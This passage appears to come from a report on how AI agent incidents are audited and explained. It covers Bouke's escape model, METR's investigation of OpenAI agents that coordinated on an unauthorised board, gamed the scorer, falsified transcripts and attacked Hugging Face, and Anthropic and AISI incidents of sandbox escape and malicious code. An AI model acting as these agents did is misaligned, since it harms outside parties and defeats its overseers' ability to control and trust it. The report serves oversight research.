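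The two reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the EU AI Act's risk tiers was 0.56, and four of the eight models did worse than chance on those tiers. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest clearer instructions for the risk tiers. With all of its suggestions in place, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classification schemes.

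This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the final comparison, and on some schemes a single incident moves the score by ten percentage points. The reviewers barely agreed on severity, so their agreement was a low standard for the models to meet. The comparison also favours the models, because the researchers scored them against a consensus but scored each reviewer against the other's unrevised answers. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

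Mengesha and colleagues found that, when deciding which incidents fitted a question, a model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. They had only three or four raters per topic and call the result a sanity check. Paeth and colleagues report that more careful definitions reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. An auditor should therefore be wary of a claimed trend in "severe" incidents unless it is reported with how closely the classifiers agreed.

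### Bouke's model of how an agent leaves its scope

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models how an agent comes to exceed its limits, which categories of harm don't explain. It then audits the published record to see whether it contains the information required to use the model. The audit covers 22 incidents and 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026.

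In the model, an agent makes a series of attempts at a task, up to a limit K. An attempt can end the run in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task in an approved way, with probability s.
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a person, with probability g.
- The agent causes an effect outside its approved scope, with probability e. Bouke calls this an escape.

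The run continues until one of the three endings occurs, even if the agent tries something out of scope and a barrier blocks it. The endings are "competing hazards" because whichever happens first rules out the others. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds a fourth ending.

The probability of an escape has two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the probability that the environment lets such an attempt succeed. An agent that tries to leave its scope 20% of the time, behind a barrier that lets 5% of those attempts through, has an e of 1%. So does an agent that tries 1% of the time with no barrier. The main fix is better training or instructions in the first case and better isolation in the second. Bouke cautions that a and b are not purely properties of the agent and the environment, respectively, since an agent may try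 more often when it sees an opening.

Few evaluations measure both how often agents attempt prohibited actions and how often they succeed. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, agents attempted such actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation, agents attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Counting only successes would make the second group look much safer, although its agents tried slightly more often.

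To escape on attempt t, the agent must get through t − 1 attempts without any ending and then escape. If the probabilities stay constant and h is their total (s + g + e), the chance of this is e(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding up these chances for the first K attempts gives the cumulative probability of an escape:

P(escape within K attempts) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose two agents never stop safely. On each attempt, the first has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of escaping, so its probability of escaping within ten attempts is 9.1% (Bouke gives 9.2%). The second has a 10% chance of each, which raises that probability to 44.6%. Both agents have a one-to-one ratio of completions to escapes, and both would escape half the time with unlimited attempts. An auditor who knew only that ratio couldn't tell which agent was safer to run for ten attempts. An operator who would tolerate a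 5% chance of an escape could allow the first agent five attempts but should allow the second none.

The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. If an agent cannot complete a task in an approved way, s is zero, and the long-run probability of an escape is e / (e + g). That probability is 25% for an agent that is three times as likely to stop safely as to escape on each attempt, and 100% for an agent that never stops and has any chance of escaping.

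### What the audit found

Only one of the 22 incidents involved an agent in ordinary deployment. Twelve occurred in evaluations and six in internal tests. In the other three, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an effect outside the approved scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. Open internet access from a supposedly isolated environment contributed to 19 incidents.

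Attempts that a barrier blocks seldom become public incidents, so a collection of incidents will consist mostly of cases where the barrier failed. The reports show how environments let agents through, but not how often, because they omit how many attempts came before the successful one. For both reasons, 20 out of 22 should not be read as an estimate of b.

Six reports describe tasks that the agent could not have completed within its scope, and nine don't make clear whether it could have. Without that information, it is hard to know what to conclude about the agent from an incident, because it may have passed over an approved way to finish the task or had no acceptable option except to stop.

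In 13 incidents the agent did not stop, and five reports omit whether it did. Of the remaining four, one involved Google's Gemini, which stopped each of its three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In another, an Anthropic research model stopped only after it had broken into a host. In a third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A report that recorded only that the agent did not stop would make this case look like persistence. In the fourth, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without approval, which Bouke counts as an out-of-scope effect, not a safe stop.

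The evaluations have gaps of their own:

| What the evaluation records | Evaluations (of 102) |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Running out of attempts separately from failing, at least partly | 20 |
| Step-by-step logs, released at least partly | 26 |
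| Everything the model needs | 0 |

These omissions limit what readers can conclude. On one set of impossible coding tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for human attention lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The evaluators did not record those flags as a separate outcome, so the published rates don't show how much of the drop came from GPT-5 safely stopping and flagging the task instead of cheating.

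Another study found no unauthorised action in 840 runs, at either low or high reasoning effort, but OpenAI's data on the Hugging Face incident show agents taking part in unauthorised communication more often at higher effort. Bouke suggests that the findings are compatible because the harness in the 840-run study blocked every prohibited action, so no violation could occur however often the agents tried. Agents in that study did probe the rules more at maximum effort.

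### The ratio of 47

OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board during an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Let D be the number of tasks discussed. The agents discussed 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D of the 700 others, so the ratio of the two shares is

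(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so Bouke can calculate the ratio without knowing D. (One sentence of the paper misprints 0.07 as 0.97, but the calculation uses the right number.) If D were 100, the agents would have discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47%, and seven of the 700 others, or 1%. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51.

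This ratio compares shares of tasks, and it doesn't show that an agent was 47 times as likely to break the rules on each attempt. A task counts once whether agents mentioned it in one message or a thousand. Agents may also have made many more attempts at the tasks they could not solve. If every attempt had the same 1% chance of leading to a mention of the task on the board, a task attempted once would have a 1% chance of being mentioned, and a task attempted 63 times would have a 47% chance. The whole difference in the D = 100 example could then come from the number of attempts, which OpenAI did not publish.

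Bouke treats the never-solved tasks as ones that agents could not complete within scope, but some may only have been too hard for the models so far. Agents that discussed a task on the board were coordinating without authorisation, but not necessarily taking part in an attack. The ratio supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks contributed to the incident, but it can't be used to predict what an agent will do on its next attempt.

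### Limits of the audit

The audit covers a few cases that someone chose to disclose, nearly all from testing or training, so it offers little evidence about ordinary use. Bouke stopped searching when two consecutive rounds of queries found nothing new, so the collection may be incomplete. Bouke also designed both the model and the audit questions, and the questions naturally favour the information the model requires.

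One auditor extracted all the answers. A second person then answered three of the questions for every incident without seeing the first auditor's answers. They agreed on 86% of answers about coordination between agents, 77% about safe stopping and only 55% about whether the task was feasible. Most of the disagreements about feasibility arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The count of nine unclear reports could therefore change with another reader, though the disagreement is also a sign that the reports are unclear.

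A further check of 50 of the 102 evaluations changed about 20% of the original answers. The answers for the other 52 still come from one person's reading. The main conclusions seem more reliable than the individual counts. Even if every ambiguous answer about safe stopping were reversed, fewer than half of the evaluations would record safe stopping as a separate outcome, and none would meet all of the model's requirements.

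### What an incident report should include

Bouke recommends a short list of fields for incident reports, based on what the audit found missing:

| Field | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether the agent could have completed the task within its approved scope |
| Stopping | Whether the agent had a way to stop or call a person, and whether it did not try or tried and failed |
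| Boundary | What let the effect happen, such as open internet access, exposed credentials or a real system mistaken for the target |
| Agents | How many took part and how they shared information |
| Dates | When the event happened, when someone detected it and when the developer disclosed it |

The dates in incident records matter because disclosure can be slow. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. An auditor who reviewed the public record in early September would not have found it.

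For evaluations, Bouke asks developers to define an attempt, state the limit and say whether the agent knows it. Bouke also asks them to record safe stops, exhausted limits and blocked attempts separately, and to release step-by-step logs. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need a record of changes to an agent's task and permissions, and of the human approvals for those changes.

A report could fill in all five fields on the list for incident reports and still omit both the number of comparable runs and the number of blocked attempts in those runs. An auditor needs the number of runs to estimate how often such incidents happen, and the number of blocked attempts to judge whether incidents are rare because the agent seldom tries or because the barriers usually hold. Developers that keep full logs could add both numbers without publishing the logs.

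## How a single incident is investigated and explained

An incident report can show what an AI system did and give some evidence of why, even if it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Actor attribution is the finding that a particular system performed an action, and a causal explanation is an account of why it did so. Lemieux and Abouzeid assess the evidence for each separately, because a record can leave no doubt about which system acted while containing very little about why.

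An investigation has five stages: preserving the logs, establishing the sequence of events, attributing the actions, forming rival explanations, and reproducing the event under changed conditions. The best-documented example is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, where outside investigators completed most of the first four stages but could not attempt the fifth with the main model involved.

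### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden "flag". The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified flaw, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way.

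METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following five days, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to private records and code.

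METR describes agents as believing and wanting things. Lemieux and Abouzeid use such verbs only to report what an agent wrote in its reasoning, without making claims about its mental states, and METR's findings can be read the same way.

### Preserving the logs

The surviving logs limit what anyone can find out later. Some of the earliest evidence was gone before METR arrived. Agents gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June and were already leaving messages there. After their traffic caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased those messages. METR saw only one transcript from that period.

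For the main period, METR worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. It traced three, or 20%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 48%. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 with a more detailed search, and 25% of a sample of about 300.

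OpenAI then supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. METR estimates that the agents in its final collection wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who receives a selection of logs can run the same check by drawing events at random from one source and counting how many appear in the other.

Even a complete log can be wrong if the agents could alter it. These agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such substitutions. Those METR found were all small, obvious tests, but its automated search missed some known cases, and a more careful substitution would have been harder to detect. Agents also regained administrator access to the repository on about 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the message board. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed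 the board's contents but can't rule it out.

### Establishing the sequence

Investigators can rule out some explanations by establishing the order of events, because a cause has to come before its effect. The transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run, so METR reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
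|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July | Agents can calculate the flag for any task, and begin large joint projects to fool the scoring program |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
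| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent manages to run its own code there |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

This sequence rules out the simplest version of the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers, because they could already calculate every flag two days earlier. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the flags alone were useless because the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. But OpenAI ran no such check, and METR believes the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

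The timing also suggests that agents joined the attack partly because they had the opportunity. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The share then rose above 90%. The agents' goal had not changed in those hours, so it alone can't explain the increase.

METR does not know why so many agents stopped on 12 July, but it suspects an outside process ended their runs. Because the agents stopped, the record doesn't show what they would have done with the information they were collecting.

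### Attributing the action

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A firm attribution required both Hugging Face's traces of the intruder and OpenAI's transcripts of its agents.

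METR attributes about 95% of the participating agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the first the "highly persistent internal model", or HPIM. METR can't rule out a small contribution from other models. It could attribute most messages to individual agents by finding the transcript where the agent wrote the message. The names on the board were weaker evidence, since anyone could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents later started signing their messages cryptographically.

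These percentages show who took part, but not whether HPIM was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing their inclinations would require knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched, which METR's report does not give. The attribution also doesn't settle who was responsible. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that no human directed the attack, but humans built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks.

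### Three accounts of why the agents acted

The first explanation to spread was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's July account this way, and Willison read the early documents similarly. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit, apparently to Hugging Face's own account, replaced strong language about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections. The more cautious wording fits what Hugging Face could know, because it could see what the intruders did on its servers but not the agents' reasoning, which was in OpenAI's logs.

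OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" by models running under reduced safeguards, but includes little about what led to those actions. OpenAI's longer technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains.

METR published its account on the same day. It examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and recorded every motive that each agent expressed:

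| Motive expressed | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's software classified the primary motive as interest in the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. But 89 agents also expressed interest in solutions or earlier attempts, so the early accounts were more incomplete than wrong. METR had no time to inspect the classifications closely, and it warns that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

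Some of the other proposed causes are compatible with these. An agent may have wanted to understand the scorer because its task was impossible, and it may have kept trying because its training had made it persistent. Bouke's ratio of 47 is evidence that impossible tasks played a role, and METR also concludes that the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. An auditor should treat two explanations as competing only if they predict different behaviour under some condition.

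One rival explanation is that the agents were following instructions. abstatisticalconsulting argued early on, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, that this was hard to believe because ExploitGym's rules excluded unrelated techniques. METR confirmed that the agents' instructions made this limit clear. A weaker version of the explanation remains possible, because agents on the board received assignments from other agents and may have taken these as instructions. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR could not pursue this under the agreed scope.

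Another possible explanation is that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood what they were doing, and found no agent that judged the attack to be an intended part of the task. Even if METR had checked 30 transcripts chosen at random, finding no such agent would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 9.5% of all agents having made that judgement. The agents' own statements are stronger evidence against a general misunderstanding. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

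### Whether reasoning traces are evidence of motive

METR's account of the motives relies heavily on reasoning traces. A trace can be evidence of motive, as a person's diary can, and it has similar weaknesses.

There are good reasons to take these traces seriously. Many agents admitted in them that their actions were unauthorised, which would be unexpected in text written to make them look good. The agents also seemed to think that nobody scoring them would read their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to change the traces. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. This matters because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, experiments that penalised visible reasoning produced reasoning that was harder to monitor.

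But the reason an agent writes down may not be the one that drove it. The message board was full of talk about the scorer, so an agent with another goal might have mentioned the scorer anyway. Suppose that an agent mainly after the scorer always mentions it, while an agent mainly after solutions mentions it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a mention is then only 1.25. These percentages are invented, but they show why 97 mentions out of 100 are weaker evidence of motive than they seem. The traces do show that the agents were thinking about the scorer and knew that the attack was out of scope.

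METR also couldn't read most of the traces. Many were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the analysing model often adopted the perspective of the agent in the trace. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. A second analysis done for METR suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the action.

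This weakens one of METR's more reassuring findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks, but the searches found only a few, weak signs of attempts to hide from people. METR says it can't exclude stronger examples. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. That finding is better supported because it is based partly on what the agents did, as well as on what they wrote.

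Investigators can test a stated motive by changing the circumstances it depends on. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, then truthfully telling them that the scorer checks only the flag should remove most of their reason to attack. If they still attacked just as often, the motive stated in the traces would not be the main cause. Nobody has published such a test for HPIM.

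### What the outside investigation could not test

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, summarise the terms on which outsiders investigated the incident. METR's report confirms each of them and adds details:

| Term | METR's account | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, six days | OpenAI first planned two days, then invited the researchers back twice | Whether the software's reading of the transcripts was right in most cases |
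| Seven agreed questions | OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour, and how well the safeguards worked |
| No queries to the main model | OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either | Whether HPIM would act the same way under changed conditions |
| Redaction of non-public information | OpenAI could redact anything except the general scope and terms | How OpenAI trained HPIM, and other details that outsiders would need to check the findings |

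OpenAI also set the period METR was to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of METR's evidence comes from 7 July onwards. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

The lack of access to HPIM weakened the causal explanation more than anything else. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model but prevented the fifth stage of the investigation. With HPIM, researchers could have rerun the tasks with only solvable programs, or with an approved way to report an impossible one, and counted how many agents still went out of scope. METR could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the participants.

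This appears to be the only independent investigation with published findings. Goyal and colleagues call it the sole external investigation, but the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike's work covered what the models did inside OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's.

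METR's and OpenAI's reports also support each other less than two independent investigations would, because both rely on logs that OpenAI collected and OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

Readers disagreed about whether the investigation should be called independent. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, one reader objected that OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Others valued having more than the company's own account. METR says the report notes every redaction by OpenAI that was important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. The findings METR does state,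 several of them unflattering to OpenAI, deserve considerable trust, but the absence of a subject from the report is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Anthropic's cyber-evaluation incidents

Anthropic's incidents show what an investigator can learn when the models are still available. In four cases, Claude models that had been told they had no internet access reached real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe one case in which a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers.

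In July Anthropic treated the incidents as an operational failure. The models had been given false information about their environment, so a model that attacked a real company might have taken it for a simulated target. Anthropic's revised explanation in September still attributed the attacks to Claude models but gave more weight to the models' own conduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic labels this conduct "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness", which means persisting despite likely harm. They treat both labels as names for patterns of behaviour, without assuming that the models have such traits.

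Anthropic's replications support the revision. About 80% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 were harmful, compared with about 30% for newer models in the same setup. If the faulty setup were the only cause, the rates should have been about equal. The setup still mattered a great deal, since even the newer models often behaved harmfully. The replications also show that harmful behaviour was common in that setting, which the original incidents alone could not establish.

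The lower rate for newer models is harder to interpret, because these models may be more careful in general or may have become better at recognising this kind of situation. An auditor can't distinguish between these explanations by replicating the original incidents, and would need scenarios that differ from the published ones.

Another way to test whether confusion explains an incident is to add signs that the action is unauthorised. A model that mistook a real company for a simulated one should stop once the signs make that mistake implausible. If it continues at the same rate, confusion is a poor explanation. Clearer information can greatly reduce the behaviour, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's supply-chain test. Such a drop could mean that the model had been confused, or that it holds back only when a prohibition is explicit.

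### What one incident proves

A well-attributed incident proves that a behaviour is possible in the setting where it occurred. At Hugging Face, that setting included disabled cyber filters, many impossible tasks, a repository that all the agents shared and budgets that let some of them run for days. The incident refutes any claim that these models could not or would not attack an outside company under those conditions. METR thinks the filters, if enabled, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it was not asked to assess this.

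The roughly 700 participating agents are much closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such an attack would begin. They read the same messages and shared the same tools, and most joined after others had shown that the attack worked.

The incident provides strong evidence about capability. METR believes the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An auditor who tested the same models one agent at a time could have measured each agent accurately and still underestimated what hundreds of them could do together.

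### Whether earlier tests had predicted the incidents

Much of what happened had precedents. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before July, according to The Decoder. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plotted incidents by how far agents had overstepped their limits and how deceptively they had acted. Its examples of overreach included breaking out of isolated environments and using exploits to reach the internet. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had, as early as March, probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal methods failed.

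The cheating METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's attempts to have another instance conceal evidence came closer still to predicting the incident. They correctly indicated that the model would exploit a test environment and might involve other agents in doing so, but they did not indicate that hundreds of agents would organise themselves or attack an outside company.

The larger gap is that even a perfect pre-release audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have examined HPIM, the model that supplied about 95% of the participants. Pre-release audits cover models that a company plans to release, and OpenAI had no plan to release HPIM.

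OpenAI had more specific warnings than any outside tester: the unauthorised message boards in training, the administrator access agents gained on 26 June and the outage of 4 July. It paused some evaluations, addressed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents set up the main message board on 8 July. ExploitGym had also acknowledged that some of the flaws might not be exploitable, so it was known beforehand that agents might be given impossible tasks.

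None of the earlier findings described here was a prediction of the attack on Hugging Face, although it is easy to read them that way in hindsight. To count as a prediction, a test report would have had to specify in advance which models were likely to do what, in what setup, and roughly how often. A forecast that agents "may cheat" would have been consistent with a harmless shortcut as well as with the attack, so the attack does little to confirm it.

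## Case-study methods from political science and criminology

METR weighed rival accounts of the Hugging Face attack partly by asking what evidence each would have left in the logs if it were true. Political scientists have developed this kind of reasoning into a method called process tracing, which they use to explain single events such as a revolution. Two criminologists have worked more broadly, checking how well theories of human rule-breaking fit the published record of AI incidents.

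### How process tracing works

In process tracing, the investigator proposes a mechanism that could have led from a cause to the outcome, works out what traces it would have left, and looks for them in the case. Crasnow, in *Process Tracing and Narrative Science*, compares this to detective work. An alibi may clear one suspect, and a newly discovered will may point to another. If the alibi turns out to be a lie, the detective has to reinterpret the earlier clues.

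Crasnow's main example is Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador. About a third of the rural poor took part in the insurgency, although it was dangerous and offered them little. Participation rose after the government repressed strikes. If people had joined for what they expected to gain, harsher repression should have deterred them, because it made joining more dangerous.

Wood conducted more than 200 interviews during and after the war. Participants spoke of moral commitment, defiance and pride in having made history, and nonparticipants did not. The interviews with nonparticipants matter as much as those with participants, because if both groups had talked the same way, these motives could not explain why only some people joined.

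### Van Evera's four tests

How much a trace counts as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the explanation were true and how likely if it were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used these two likelihoods to distinguish four tests.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the explanation is true, such as a suspect's vague motive. A hoop test checks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true, but could easily exist even if it were false. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that day, but so were thousands of other people. Failing a hoop test nearly rules out an explanation, while passing it only leaves the explanation possible.

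In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports a hypothesis, but not finding it does little to weaken it. Someone found holding a smoking gun over the body is probably the murderer, but most murderers are never found like that. In a doubly decisive test, the evidence is expected if the hypothesis is true and unlikely otherwise. For example, clear camera footage of the killer's face would identify one suspect and rule out the others.

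Each test can be expressed as a pair of likelihood ratios, one for finding the trace and one for not finding it. The probabilities here are invented:

| Test | Chance of the trace if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
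| Doubly decisive | 98% | 2% | 49 | 0.02 |

A ratio of 0.04 means the result is 25 times as probable if the explanation is false as if it is true. Someone who gave the explanation a 50% chance beforehand would now give it about 4%.

The last column assumes that the investigator would have found the trace if it existed. Suppose instead that logs are missing and a search finds an existing trace only half the time. The chance of finding the hoop-test trace then falls to 49% if the explanation is true and 25% if it is false. The ratio for not finding it rises from 0.04 to 0.68, so the hoop test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. An auditor therefore needs to know how complete the logs are before ruling out an explanation because a trace is absent from them.

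### A hoop test on AISI's July 2026 tests

AISI's incident report does not present its investigation as process tracing, so applying Van Evera's tests to its findings only illustrates how an auditor could use the tests.

Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. One possible cause is a faulty prompt. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to wrongly treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post, adds that the error marked the intended entry point as out of bounds.

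If the faulty prompts were the whole cause, agents with correct instructions should have stayed within scope. But AISI reports that in some runs the agent acted the same way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so this explanation fails a hoop test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the same AISI findings, so an auditor should not count it as separate evidence.

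The explanation might still hold if an agent with a faulty prompt led a correctly instructed agent astray, since the runs influenced one another. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Chaos Labs reports that agents in separate runs took over the same account and used a shared repository as a message board. To rule this out, an auditor would look for a correctly instructed agent that left its scope before it encountered anything from another run. AISI does not say in its public summary whether there was one.

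Even without that gap, the test rules out only the claim that faulty prompts were the whole cause. The prompts may still have made the behaviour more common. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. It also reports that, in a separate cyber evaluation that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's own infrastructure. This incident is straw-in-the-wind evidence that impossible tasks provoke such behaviour, because we would also expect it from a model that cheats whenever a task is hard.

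### What remains unexplained

Every run in the evaluation had open internet access and disabled cyber filters, so these conditions help explain how the actions were possible, but not why they occurred in ten runs and not in the other 112. The same is true of the lack of any rule about internet use, which OpenAI says AISI identified as a potential contributing cause.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt that AISI published and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. One agent created a fake reviewer to vouch for its malicious code. This is weak evidence that the agent knew it was breaking the rules, because the attack worked by deceiving the project's maintainer, and an agent that thought the attack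 was allowed would have needed the fake reviewer just as much. An attempt to hide the attack from AISI would be much stronger evidence.

Another possibility is that the agent mistook real people for part of the exercise. According to Chaos Labs, the agent searched GitHub for names from the simulated network and found an unrelated project whose name contained one of them. It then found a developer whose email address shared a term with the network's records, and concluded that the project and the developer were both part of the exercise.

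An incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, provides stronger evidence of mistaken identity than the AISI case. OpenAI reports that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain, and that the model attacked that site. A model looking for any real victim would be unlikely to pick this one out of millions, so the match is close to a smoking gun. In the AISI case, the agent searched for matching names, and such a search usually finds one, so the match is consistent with mistaken identity but does much less to confirm it.

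In its technical report, AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

The difference between models is also unexplained. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised a test. Anthropic's replications did not settle this question.

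### Lemieux and Abouzeid's study of 18 incidents

Process tracing starts from one event and looks for its explanation. Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, started from existing theories instead. They examined which criminological theories fit the documented behaviour of AI agents and who could have prevented that behaviour. They call the agents "deviant" rather than criminal because a crime normally requires intent. An agent is deviant in this sense if it breaks a rule held by someone, such as the developer, the user or the owner of an affected system.

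The study is presented as a set of plausibility probes, a term from the political scientist Harry Eckstein. Researchers use a plausibility probe to check whether a theory applies to a new subject before they invest in a full test. A theory that passes the probe deserves that test.

The cases are 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026, each with an accessible primary source such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's own account. Lemieux and Abouzeid excluded incidents known only from press reports and incidents that a human had directed. The cases include the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic's cyber-evaluation incidents and AISI's July tests. In one of the others, an agent made up nine data values and said it had copied them from a chart. In another, agents quietly stopped pursuing part of a research task after reading another agent's objections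 in a shared notebook.

Each entry has an evidence profile with four parts: the setting, the independence of the source, the confidence that an AI agent performed the act, and the confidence in the stated reason. A few entries show how these vary:

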